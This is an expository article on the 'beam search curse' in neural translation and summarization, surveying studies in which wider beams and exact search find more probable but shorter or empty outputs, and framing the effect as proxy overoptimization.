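# The beam search curse in neural text generation as a case of proxy overoptimization

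## Sentence probability, beam search and proxy objectives

Beam search is a standard method for generating text with a neural translation or summarization model. It looks for the output the model gives the highest probability, and the beam width sets how many candidates it keeps as it searches. A wider beam generally finds more probable text, but beyond a fairly small width, the text gets worse.

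Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that in almost every case quality peaked at a beam width between 4 and about 30 and then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named the effect in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*. Older phrase-based statistical systems, by contrast, used beams of 100 to 500, and their translations improved as the beam widened.

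The search is working as designed when this happens. It looks for text with high probability, and a wider search finds text with higher probability. But people want good text, and probability is only a proxy for that. Later work on AI systems uses the term "overoptimization" for optimizing a proxy too far. Whether the term fits here depends on exactly how the probability is defined and how the search raises it.

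### How a model gives a sentence a probability

A neural translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the source sentence and the tokens produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output is the product of these. For a source sentence $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, with $y_{T+1}$ standing for a special token that marks the end:

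$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T+1} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

In the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, Neubig (2017) splits the probability of the three-word sentence "she went home" into four factors: the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of the sentence ending after all three words.

Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice everyone works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

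$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

This sum is the output's log-probability; papers also call it the model score or the likelihood. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every added token lowers the score, and no later token can raise it again.

Where do the probabilities come from? Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, one of the papers that established the approach, trained a model on 12 million English sentences with their French translations. Training adjusted the model to make the average log-probability of the human translations as high as possible. With $S$ for the set of training pairs, the quantity to maximize is

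$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \log P(y \mid x)$$

Since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, training works one token at a time. The model receives the source and the preceding tokens of the human translation, and training slightly raises the probability of the token the translator wrote next. Training involves no search and no comparison of complete translations to judge which is better. The formula contains no measure of quality, so good translations get high probability to the extent that they resemble what translators wrote and the model has learned that resemblance properly.

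Much of the trouble comes from the end-of-sentence token, which allows outputs of any length: the model keeps producing tokens until this one comes up. The token is an ordinary vocabulary entry, with some probability at every position, including the first. If it comes first, the output is empty, and its probability is a single factor, with no further factors to lower it. As Yang and colleagues point out, statistical systems also favoured short translations (a bonus for each word kept this in check), but they stopped only once they had covered the whole source sentence. A neural system can stop with any amount of the source untranslated.

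### Greedy search and beam search

Once the model exists, the usual plan is to output its mode, the single output with the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

Checking every possible output is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) calculate in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$ outputs of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

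Greedy search gets around this problem with the least computation. It picks the most probable first token, then the most probable token after that one, and continues until the end token is the most probable. The results are often decent, but greedy search can miss the mode, because the most probable token at one step may lead only to continuations of middling probability, while the second most probable token leads to a highly probable one that greedy search never considers.

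Beam search hedges against this by keeping several partial outputs alive. With a beam width of $k$ it runs as follows.

1. Start from a single partial output with no tokens and a log-probability of 0.
2. Extend every partial output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the running total.
3. Rank all the extended outputs together, keep the best $k$ and throw the rest away.
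4. Take any survivor that ends in the end-of-sentence token out of the beam and put it on a separate list of finished outputs.
5. Go back to step 2. When the search stops, return the finished output with the highest log-probability.

With a beam width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000, one round scores 160,000 candidates and keeps 5. A beam width of 1 is greedy search. The search never reconsiders candidates dropped in step 3.

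Step 4 follows the version in Sutskever and colleagues, but there are others. In Stahlberg and Byrne's algorithm, finished outputs stay in the beam and compete with the partial ones, and the search ends when the best item in the beam is finished. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, complained that much of the literature assumes this second version while popular software libraries run the first, usually stopping once they have collected $k$ finished outputs. Under that stopping rule, the beam width also determines how long the search runs.

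The choice of implementation can matter a good deal. Kasai and colleagues scored summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset, by their overlap with human-written summaries. The library version scored 30.3, the version that leaves finished outputs in the beam scored 28.0, and greedy search scored 30.7. On translation, the two beam search versions scored about the same. A result for "beam search at width 10" therefore depends partly on how the search was implemented.

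### A worked example

Take the German sentence "Die Katze schläft", for which the right translation is "the cat sleeps", and suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the first token: "the" 0.55, "a" 0.25, "that" 0.10, and end-of-sentence 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. After "the", the right translation continues like this:

| Token | Its probability | Probability so far | Log-probability so far |
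|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| cat | 0.40 | 0.22 | −1.51 |
| sleeps | 0.50 | 0.11 | −2.21 |
| end-of-sentence | 0.40 | 0.044 | −3.12 |

Suppose also that this path leads the beam at every step and that no other non-empty output reaches a probability of 0.044. The empty output has a probability of 0.05, or a log-probability of −3.00, so it is the mode by a small margin.

When the search sets finished outputs aside, only "the" survives the first round at width 1. At width 2 "the" and "a" survive, and at width 3 "the", "a" and "that" survive. The end token ranks fourth, so it is dropped at all three widths. The search never goes back to the first position, so it can no longer return the empty output. Each of these widths returns "the cat sleeps".

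At width 4, the end token ranks just high enough to be kept at the first step. This completes the empty output, which joins the finished list with probability 0.05. The search continues, finds "the cat sleeps" as before, and adds it with probability 0.044. The system returns the empty output because its probability is higher. Every larger width gives the same result.

With the other version of the algorithm, a beam width of 4 might have been safe. Suppose "the dog" has a probability of 0.11 after two tokens, "a cat" 0.10 and "the kitten" 0.08. Together with "the cat" at 0.22, they fill all four places in the beam, and the empty output, at 0.05, drops out in the second round.

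The literature distinguishes two kinds of error. A search error occurs when the search fails to find the mode, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. A search error can still produce a good output. In the example, "the cat sleeps" is a perfect translation, but returning it is a search error because it isn't the mode. The model error is present at every beam width, but a search error happens to hide it at widths 1 to 3. At width 4, the search finds the mode, which is the empty output. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty output was also the mode for about half of the sentences in a real test set.

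Search errors don't always help. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical language model, trained before Joe Biden became president, that is asked for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy search returns "James", because "Ja" is the most probable opening piece. Beam search finds the mode, "John". The right answer is "Joe", to which the model gives a very low probability. Greedy search makes a search error by missing the mode, but both answers are wrong. Better search therefore does no harm here, whereas in the translation example it replaces a perfect answer with a useless one. Whether it does harm depends on which outputs the model overrates and whether a narrow beam would have reached them.

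### Measuring translation quality

To say that text gets worse, one needs a measure of quality, and for most of this research that measure is BLEU. It compares a system's output with a human translation, the reference, by counting shared word sequences. Let $p_1$ be the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, $p_2$ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares times a correction for length:

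$$\text{BLEU} = bp \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad bp = \min\left\{e^{\,1 - 1/lr},\; 1\right\}$$

Here $lr$ is the length ratio, the output length divided by the reference length, and $bp$ is the brevity penalty. Without the penalty, systems could raise their scores by stopping early. If the reference is "the cat sleeps on the old sofa" and the output is "the cat sleeps on", every word and sequence in the output matches, so all four shares equal 1. The length ratio is 4/7, which makes the penalty $e^{-0.75}$, about 0.47, and cuts the otherwise perfect score by more than half. (In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the score.) The penalty grows as the output gets shorter. A length ratio of 0.9 lowers the score by about 10%, 0.75 by 28%, and 0.5 by 63%. Output that is too long gets no such penalty, though its extra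 words tend to lower the shares.

Wide beams produce short output, so the curse might be an artefact of BLEU's brevity penalty. Yang and colleagues reply that a translation with only 75% of the reference's length must have left out something that it should have translated. That seems right for large shortfalls but is less obvious for small ones, since a terse translation can be complete and BLEU would still mark it down. BLEU is also a crude measure of quality in general. Kasai and colleagues reported in 2022 that newer automatic metrics track human judgement better than scores based on word overlap, though human judgements themselves aren't always consistent.

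### Log-probability as a proxy objective

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. Josifoski and colleagues describe log-probability as such a proxy. The goal of a task is an output with high utility, which in translation means one that conveys the source well, but most useful notions of utility are hard to optimize directly, so practitioners optimize likelihood instead. BLEU can't replace log-probability when a system is in use because it requires a reference translation, which users don't have. Log-probability can be computed for any output without a reference.

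The word "overoptimization" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which uses it for optimizing a learned proxy so hard that the true objective suffers. The paper ties this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its experiments with reward models, which are trained to predict how people will judge an output, the true score first rose and then fell as optimization pushed the proxy up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization more precisely as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

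A proxy is overoptimized when it keeps rising while the goal first improves and then gets worse. It isn't enough for the proxy to overstate the gains, or for the gains to level off. In beam search, the proxy is log-probability, the goal is translation quality, and the beam width measures how hard the search optimizes. BLEU is the usual measure of translation quality, so it is also a proxy, but the search never optimizes it.

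The cat example shows only the decline in quality at larger widths, since its output is already perfect at width 1. The initial improvement comes from sentences where greedy search makes a mistake that keeping a few more candidates avoids. In the experiments of Sutskever and colleagues, an ensemble of five models scored 33.0 BLEU at width 1, 34.5 at width 2 and 34.8 at width 12. The curve for a whole test set averages over both kinds of sentence, and it turns downward once widening the beam loses more on some sentences than it gains on others.

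Treating beam width as optimization effort also fits recent writing on reward models. Aouad and colleagues describe that effort as a budget, measured by how far the system has moved from its starting point, and ask how large the budget should be. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) similarly ask how wide a beam should be. They model beam search as picking the highest of many noisy scores and derive a maximum useful width, beyond which they expect further search to do harm. Their beams hold whole reasoning steps rather than tokens, so their numbers don't carry over to translation systems.

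Beam width is only a rough measure of search effort, and doubling it doesn't double the effort in any precise sense. On a single sentence, a wider beam can even return a less probable output than a narrow one, because continuations of the extra candidates can crowd out a path that the narrow beam would have followed to the end. The claim that the proxy rises with width therefore applies to averages over many sentences.

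## How output quality changes as the beam widens

### Wide beams in statistical translation

Researchers who moved from statistical to neural translation had good reason to expect wider beams to help. In the older phrase-based systems, beam width limited how many partial translations the search kept for each input word. According to *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, widening the beam typically improved both the model score and BLEU, with diminishing returns.

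*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) cites two early warnings. In 1990, Brown and colleagues noted that their model, one of the first statistical translation systems, scored long English strings too low, which gave short strings an unfair advantage. In 2001, Germann and colleagues called search errors that improve the output "fortuitous".

In statistical systems, other parts of the model counteracted the bias. Some systems scored the length of the output given the length of the source. Some had a fertility model, which assigned a probability to the number of target words each source word produced. Translating a 20-word sentence as nothing required 20 separate choices of zero words, most of them improbable. Phrase-based systems had the coverage rule and the bonus for each word described earlier. A standard neural model has none of these parts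 and has to learn the right length from its training examples.

### Early reports from speech recognition and image captioning

Some of the first evidence that wider beams can worsen neural models' output came from outside translation. In *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) built a speech recognizer that writes its transcript one character at a time. When they added a separate language model to the score, wide beams often returned incomplete transcripts.

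Chorowski and Jaitly give the scores for one recording, a sentence about counting votes. The recognizer gave the correct transcript a log-probability of −34.5. A search of width 100 returned a transcript that lacked the opening clause and scored −19.9. The empty transcript scored −12.5, better than either, and the added language model also scored it highest. The problem was less visible with narrow beams, because the search dropped the truncated transcripts along the way. Once Chorowski and Jaitly rewarded transcripts for covering more of the recording, wider beams reduced the error rate, and they typically used a width of 200.

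In image captioning, the best beam was surprisingly narrow. The original version of the captioning system in *Show and Tell* (2016) had used only widths of 1 and 20. While preparing for a competition, the team tried several more and compared them using CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a caption with human-written ones. A width of 3 scored best, and narrowing the beam raised the score more than any other single change. The team reasoned that a wider beam should always give better sentences if likelihood matched human judgement, so either the model had overfitted its training data or likelihood was the wrong objective. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) reports a best width of 2 on the same dataset, but its demonstrations use 5 because beam search seemed to matter more for images unlike the training set.

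### Width sweeps in neural translation

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) reported the most dramatic of the early translation results in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*. They trained a Chinese–English system on 1.25 million sentence pairs and ran it at three beam widths, ranking outputs once by log-probability and once by log-probability divided by length, a correction called length normalization. The reference translations averaged 27.0 words.

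| Beam width | Average length | BLEU | Average length, normalized | BLEU, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.9 | 35.46 | 32.3 | 34.51 |
| 100 | 17.9 | 25.80 | 32.7 | 33.39 |
| 1000 | 4.6 | 1.38 | 33.9 | 29.50 |

At width 1000 the uncorrected system is useless because it translates a typical sentence into only four or five words. Tu and colleagues also ran Moses, a standard phrase-based system, at width 100. Across their test sets, Moses scored 28.4 BLEU, while the neural system scored 30.7 at width 10 and 28.0 at width 100, even with length normalization. The neural system's lead over the older system therefore depended on a narrow beam.

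The wide beam did find good translations. Tu and colleagues calculated the best BLEU that anyone could reach by picking the right candidate from each final list, and it rose from 34.3 at width 10 to 40.2 at width 100. The model simply ranked better candidates below worse ones. When the team added a second score, for how well another network could rebuild the source sentence from the translation, BLEU on the validation set rose with width, from 36.3 to 37.4 to 37.8. (Part of the gain came from training with that score as well as ranking by it.)

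Other systems lost much less. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) trained an English–German model four times from different starting points and averaged the results. BLEU was 20.66 at width 1 (greedy search), 21.55 at width 3, 21.60 at 5, 21.57 at 10, 21.47 at 25 and 21.10 at 100. BLEU fell by half a point from the best width to the widest, and width 100 still beat greedy search. Scores varied between training runs by a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the differences among widths 3 to 25 mean little. For English–French translation of United Nations documents, *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) found that beam width made almost no difference. Width 5 came within 0.2 BLEU of the maximum, and going beyond 5 to 7 brought no significant gain.

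One study can find a collapse and another a half-point dip partly because they test up to different maximum beam widths. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a Russian–English system at widths from 10 to 1000. The loss was mild up to width 150, with BLEU falling from 24.9 at width 10 to 23.3 at width 100 and 22.5 at width 150. At width 1000, BLEU was 3.7 and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

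The range of widths tested can't fully explain the differences, because Tu and colleagues lost nearly ten points by width 100. The system and the language pair also matter. Koehn and Knowles tested a set of systems from the University of Edinburgh and found that the best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Length normalization moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and raised the best score in five of the eight language pairs, but quality still dropped at larger widths. Shi and colleagues ran four systems at width 512 on 200 sentences each. The German–English output was about a quarter as long as the reference, while the Japanese–Chinese output was about three quarters as long.

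In the survey *Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg (2019) reports that the best beam width also depends on the training method and the network design. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, usually works best with a narrower beam than the recurrent networks before it. When Stahlberg tested an English–German Transformer at different widths, BLEU peaked at width 10 and then declined steadily. The log-probability of the output, relative to that of greedy search, kept improving as the beam widened, so the result fits the definition of overoptimization.

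### Whether the fall is an artefact of BLEU

For uncorrected systems, the brevity penalty arithmetically accounts for nearly all of the fall in BLEU. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English results, the length ratio at width 1000 is 0.31, which makes the brevity penalty about 0.11. Dividing the score by that penalty gives about 34, compared with about 28 at width 10, where the length ratio is 0.90. The words the system still produced at width 1000 therefore matched the reference at least as well as those at width 10, perhaps because it still produced full output for the easier sentences.

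The fall in BLEU still reflects a real loss of quality. More than two thirds of the text had disappeared, and the brevity penalty is meant to lower the score when text is missing. Murray and Chiang also measured METEOR, which counts matching stems and synonyms as well as exact words, and gives heavy weight to how much of the reference the output covers. It fell from 30.9 to 12.8.

In one of their experiments, on English–French, widening the beam from 10 to 100 took the output from 3% too long to exactly the right length. BLEU rose from 25.8 to 26.1 while METEOR fell from 47.8 to 47.2, so BLEU hid an early decline. These changes are small, but they show that the bias can run in either direction. A system whose output is too long can gain BLEU from a wider beam just because the output gets shorter.

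Tu and colleagues' results with normalization are better evidence that short output is not the only problem. The average output was longer than the average reference at every width, so BLEU's brevity penalty had little or no effect, but the score still fell by five points between width 10 and width 1000.

He, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, compared widths 5 and 100 using BLEU, METEOR and COMET, a neural metric that scores a translation by its meaning rather than by counting shared words. At width 100, their larger English–German model's COMET score fell from 0.498 to 0.426 and its BLEU score from 28.9 to 27.4. The larger German–English model's losses were slight (0.539 to 0.527 in COMET), and the smaller one's scores barely changed on either metric. Shi and colleagues say that human evaluators also judge wide-beam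 translations to be worse, though they give no figures. On this evidence the fall is real, and any reasonable metric would detect it where it is large, but a drop of a few tenths of a BLEU point might not show up on other metrics.

### How many sentences get worse

He and colleagues also compared the BLEU scores of individual sentences at beam widths 5 and 100. Of the 3,004 sentences in their English–German test set, 1,968 scored the same at both widths, 506 improved at width 100, and 530 got worse. For German–English, 515 improved and 513 got worse. The wider beam therefore made about one in six sentences worse. The abstract says that fewer than 30% of sentences are affected, but that figure also covers search errors.

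Nearly equal numbers of sentences improved and got worse, yet the English–German system lost 1.5 BLEU overall, so the losses must be larger than the gains. He and colleagues found that for most sentences, the wider beam raised the log-probability only a little, and quality was about as likely to go up as down. Where it raised this proxy a lot, quality tended to fall. This pattern suggests a remedy they mention, which is to identify the vulnerable sentences and use a narrow beam only for those.

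The proportions are worse on text unlike the models' training data. On 1,267 medical sentences, a beam width of 100 made 38% of the English–German translations worse and improved 27%. For German–English, it made 27% worse and improved 22%.

He and colleagues saved their model every 10,000 training steps, up to 300,000, and compared beam widths of 5 and 100 each time. They found no strong correlation between the model's accuracy and the loss in corpus BLEU from the wider beam. As accuracy rose, the gap in quality between the best available candidate among the 100 and the best among the 5 grew. Better models therefore had more to gain from a wide beam in principle, but ranking candidates by probability didn't achieve that gain.

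### Summarization

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which, like BLEU, measures overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version combines the share of the output that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the output covers. A summary that is too short covers less of the reference and scores lower, so ROUGE needs no separate brevity penalty.

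The most useful comparison with translation comes from Shaham and Levy's *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021). They ran the same search at widths from 1 to 320 on three tasks: English–French translation, German–English translation with single characters as tokens, and summarization on XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. The summarizer was BART, a model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for summarization. None of the scores includes a length correction.

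| Beam width | English–French (BLEU) | XSum (ROUGE-L) | German–English by character (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 36.5 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 33.5 |
| 20 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| 40 | 39.6 | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| 80 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| 160 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 5.3 |
| 320 | 11.8 | 28.1 | 5.3 |

All three columns rise and then fall, but the summarization scores fall much less. From their best widths to width 320, XSum loses 23% of its score and English–French loses 71%. Even at width 80, the summaries score slightly above greedy search. But ROUGE and BLEU points aren't equivalent, and the summarizer differs from the translation models in its training as well as its task, so the table doesn't show whether the smaller drop is due to the task or to BART.

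The character-level system's output degrades earliest as the beam widens, and the worked example of the cat suggests a reason. When tokens are words or pieces of words, the end-of-sentence token is one of tens of thousands of candidates for a place in the beam. An alphabet with punctuation provides far fewer candidates, so a beam of 80 or 160 probably keeps the end token at the first step even if the model gives it a low probability.

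Other summarization results are mixed. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports a sharp decline in average ROUGE as the beam widens. On CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are longer than XSum's, *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) found that choosing outputs by maximum probability scored 9.0 points below greedy search. By contrast, *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021) fixed the length of each summary in advance, between 7 and 16 tokens, and tried beam widths from 1 to 20. The widest beam tended to do best. This would be expected if wide beams do most of their harm by shortening the output, although 20 is not a very wide beam.

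The beam width at which summary quality peaks can depend on which aspect of quality one measures. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), the factual accuracy of BART's summaries improved slightly as the beam widened from 1 to 32. Shaham and Levy's ROUGE scores on XSum, which measure overlap with a reference, began to fall within that range.

### How the stopping rule changes the curve

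All of these curves depend on when the search stops. Popular software libraries usually stop after $k$ finished outputs, where $k$ is the beam width, so increasing the width from 5 to 50 also lengthens the search.

Kasai and colleagues separated the two effects with a one-line change to the library algorithm. They added a "patience factor" $p$ that stops the search after $k \cdot p$ finished outputs. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary rule, while a larger $p$ lengthens the search and a smaller $p$ shortens it. For translation at width 5, doubling the patience factor raised COMET by 0.1 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale in all eight language directions they tested. For summarization, halving the patience factor raised ROUGE-L from 30.3 to 31.2 on CNN/DailyMail and from 34.4 to 35.4 on XSum.

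Translation quality improved when the search ran longer at a fixed width, even though other experiments show it falling when the beam is much wider. Only some ways of adding search do harm. Kasai and colleagues suggest that summarization benefits from stopping early because summaries are meant to be concise.

These effects are large enough to complicate comparisons between studies. On XSum, at the same beam width, the textbook version, which leaves finished outputs in the beam, scored 33.1, and the library version with halved patience scored 35.4. That 2.3-point gap is as large as the loss Shaham and Levy measured between width 10 and width 160. Using a fine-tuned BART on XSum at about the same width, Shaham and Levy found the textbook version a point better than greedy search, while Kasai and colleagues found it more than a point worse. The two studies used somewhat different sets of articles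 and different length corrections, either of which might explain the disagreement. The exact width at which any one published curve turns therefore deserves little weight.

### Width sweeps on recent language models

The question comes up less often with large language models, because many applications don't search for a probable output at all. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough for beam search, and that sampling tokens according to their probabilities is now more common for open-ended text. Translation remains an exception. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still varies the beam width, across a broad set of languages. It notes that the earlier studies of the decline covered very few languages, most of them with plentiful training data, so their best widths may not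 hold for other languages.

Two other studies from 2026 varied the beam width on newer models. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, beam search supplies candidate sentences and a separate selector assembles the summary from them. With the language model Llama-3-8B, widening the beam from 4 to 12 raised one automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary from 76.0 to 87.6. Two other factuality measures were highest at width 4, and ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell. This doesn't directly test the curse, because the system doesn't simply return the most probable text, but overlap and one measure of faithfulness again moved in opposite directions as the number of candidates grew.

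Dalal and colleagues ran beam search over reasoning steps with three 7-billion-parameter models, on 5,975 questions from ten subject areas. When they ranked the steps by perplexity, a measure computed from the model's own token probabilities, search gave no benefit at any width they tried. In translation, by contrast, a few extra candidates nearly always helped. When they ranked the steps with a separate model trained to judge reasoning, the best width was at the wide end of the range.

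## Exact search and the empty translation

Beam search can miss the mode at any width, so the width sweeps don't show where the decline in quality ends. In 2019 Stahlberg and Byrne answered this with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode. It is too slow for everyday translation, but they built it to study the model. Because exact search makes no search errors, any fault in the output must come from the model or from the decision to seek its mode.

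### How exact search works

The method works because each added token lowers an output's probability. If the search has already found a complete translation with a probability of 0.05, it can drop any partial output at 0.04, along with every translation that begins that way, because none of them can be the most probable translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne combine this rule with depth-first search, which follows one partial output as far as it can before backing up to try another.

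1. Run ordinary beam search and take the log-probability of its output as the bound.
2. Start from a partial output with no tokens.
3. Extend the current partial output by each token in the vocabulary in turn, beginning with the end-of-sentence token.
4. If the new score is below the bound, drop the extended output and everything that would follow from it.
5. If the score passes and the new token is the end token, the output is complete. If it beats the bound, store it and raise the bound to its score.
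6. If the score passes and the output is still partial, repeat from step 3 with the longer output, then come back for the remaining tokens.
7. When nothing is left to extend, return the stored output. If no output ever beat the starting bound, beam search had already found the mode.

The score of any complete output is a lower bound on the mode's score. Beam search finds a good bound with little compute, so the exact search can start dropping partial outputs immediately. Trying the end token first also helps, because it completes the current output in one step and may raise the bound before the search tries longer continuations. The order in which the search tries tokens affects only its speed.

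In the earlier cat example, a narrow beam finds "the cat sleeps", and its probability of 0.044 becomes the starting bound. Exact search first tries the end token, and the empty output raises the bound to 0.05. Only "the", "a" and "that" score above this as first tokens, so the search discards the other 31,996 tokens in the 32,000-token vocabulary, along with every output that starts with them. It then works through the outputs that remain. "The cat sleeps" has a probability of 0.11 before its end token but only 0.044 with it, so it loses to the empty output.

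The bound also limits how many partial outputs the search has to extend. Two different partial outputs of the same length can't begin the same translation, so the probabilities of all partial outputs of one length add up to at most 1. With a bound of 0.05, no more than 20 of them can survive at any length. Real sentences have much lower bounds. If the best output has a log-probability of −9, up to about 8,000 partial outputs can survive at each length. A probable empty output raises the bound and reduces the work, so exact search is feasible partly because the model gives the empty output too much probability.

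The amount of computation exact search needs varies widely between sentences. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) counted how many partial outputs the model had to process. About half of their translation sentences needed no more than 1,000, while some needed around 100,000. For comparison, a beam of width 10 processes 300 for a 30-token output. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) got the same guarantee faster with Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the most probable partial output next, using the score of the empty output as their bound.

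### The most probable translation is often empty

Stahlberg and Byrne ran three searches on a standard English–German test set of 2,169 news sentences. They used the smaller standard Transformer, known as "base".

| Search | Search errors | Empty outputs | Length ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

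Exact search gets the highest possible log-probability on every sentence, and the translations are worthless. For more than half of the sentences, the model gives its highest probability to an output with no words in it. (The BLEU score and length ratio for exact search don't quite fit together. Under the usual formula, a ratio of 0.06 would push BLEU to practically zero, and a score of 2.1 needs a ratio of at least 0.2. The conclusion is the same either way.)

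Beam search is fairly good at finding the mode when the mode isn't empty. Neither greedy search nor beam search with width 10 ever returned an empty output, so both made a search error on all of the 51.8% of sentences with an empty mode. Their remaining errors covered 21.8% of the test set for greedy search and 5.9% for width 10. Among sentences with a non-empty mode, greedy search therefore missed the mode about 45% of the time and width 10 about 12% of the time.

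This also explains why wider beams reduce search errors so slowly. A width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. It could have gone below 51.8% only by returning empty translations. Stahlberg and colleagues tried widths up to 500 on four language pairs, and beam search still missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in each. Translation quality can fall sharply by that width. On 1,000 English–French sentences, Meister and colleagues measured 36.4 BLEU at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500.

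The mode is more often empty for long source sentences. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, it was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the experiment with a Chinese–English model and found an empty mode for 57.7% of sentences, again more often for longer ones. The probability of the empty output fell as the source got longer, but the probability of the best full translation fell faster, so empty modes became more common.

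The share of empty modes also depends on the model. Stahlberg and Byrne found 47.7% for a recurrent network, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger Transformer, which also had the best BLEU score with beam search, 31.7. The larger Transformer came from a highly tuned competition entry, so its size may not be the only reason it did better. But size does seem to help. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained English–German Transformers of several sizes on the same data, and the share fell from 64.7% for the standard model to 44.7% for one with twice the internal width.

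Some tasks don't have this problem. Stahlberg and colleagues trained the same kind of network to correct grammatical errors, and beam search made no search errors at any width above 10. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce a required form of a given word. It found that the empty string was almost never the mode and greedy search often found the mode. Both tasks allow few correct answers for each input. The problem remains in open-ended tasks, and Yoshida and colleagues found empty modes even in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters.

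### Exact search at a fixed length

The empty translation is the extreme case of the model's general bias towards short translations, so banning it does not fix the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, the outputs bunched at 30% to 50% of the source length.

Such constraints make the search much slower, because excluding the empty output lowers the starting bound, so the search prunes fewer partial outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne stopped any search that took more than a day on a single sentence, and they report the minimum-length run for only 73.0% of the test set. Their other runs cover 48.3%.

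| Search (48.3% of the test set) | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Width 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the length of the width-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Width 10, length-normalized | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, length-normalized | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Constraining exact search to the length of the beam's output separates two things beam search might get wrong, the length and the choice of words at that length. The score is the same, 37.0, so any search errors the beam made among outputs of equal length had no measurable effect on it. Constraining exact search to the reference length instead raises the score by 0.9 BLEU. No real system has access to that length, but the result is the best score in the table, so on these sentences finding the most probable output does no harm once the length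 is right.

The length-normalized run needed a different bound, because once the log-probability is divided by length, a very probable token can raise the score, which otherwise only falls. Stahlberg and Byrne set a separate bound for each possible length. If the beam's output averages −0.5 per token, counting the end token, a 4-word output needs a total of −2.5 to match it, and a 14-word output needs −7.5. The search can drop a partial output only once its total is below the bound for every length it could still reach.

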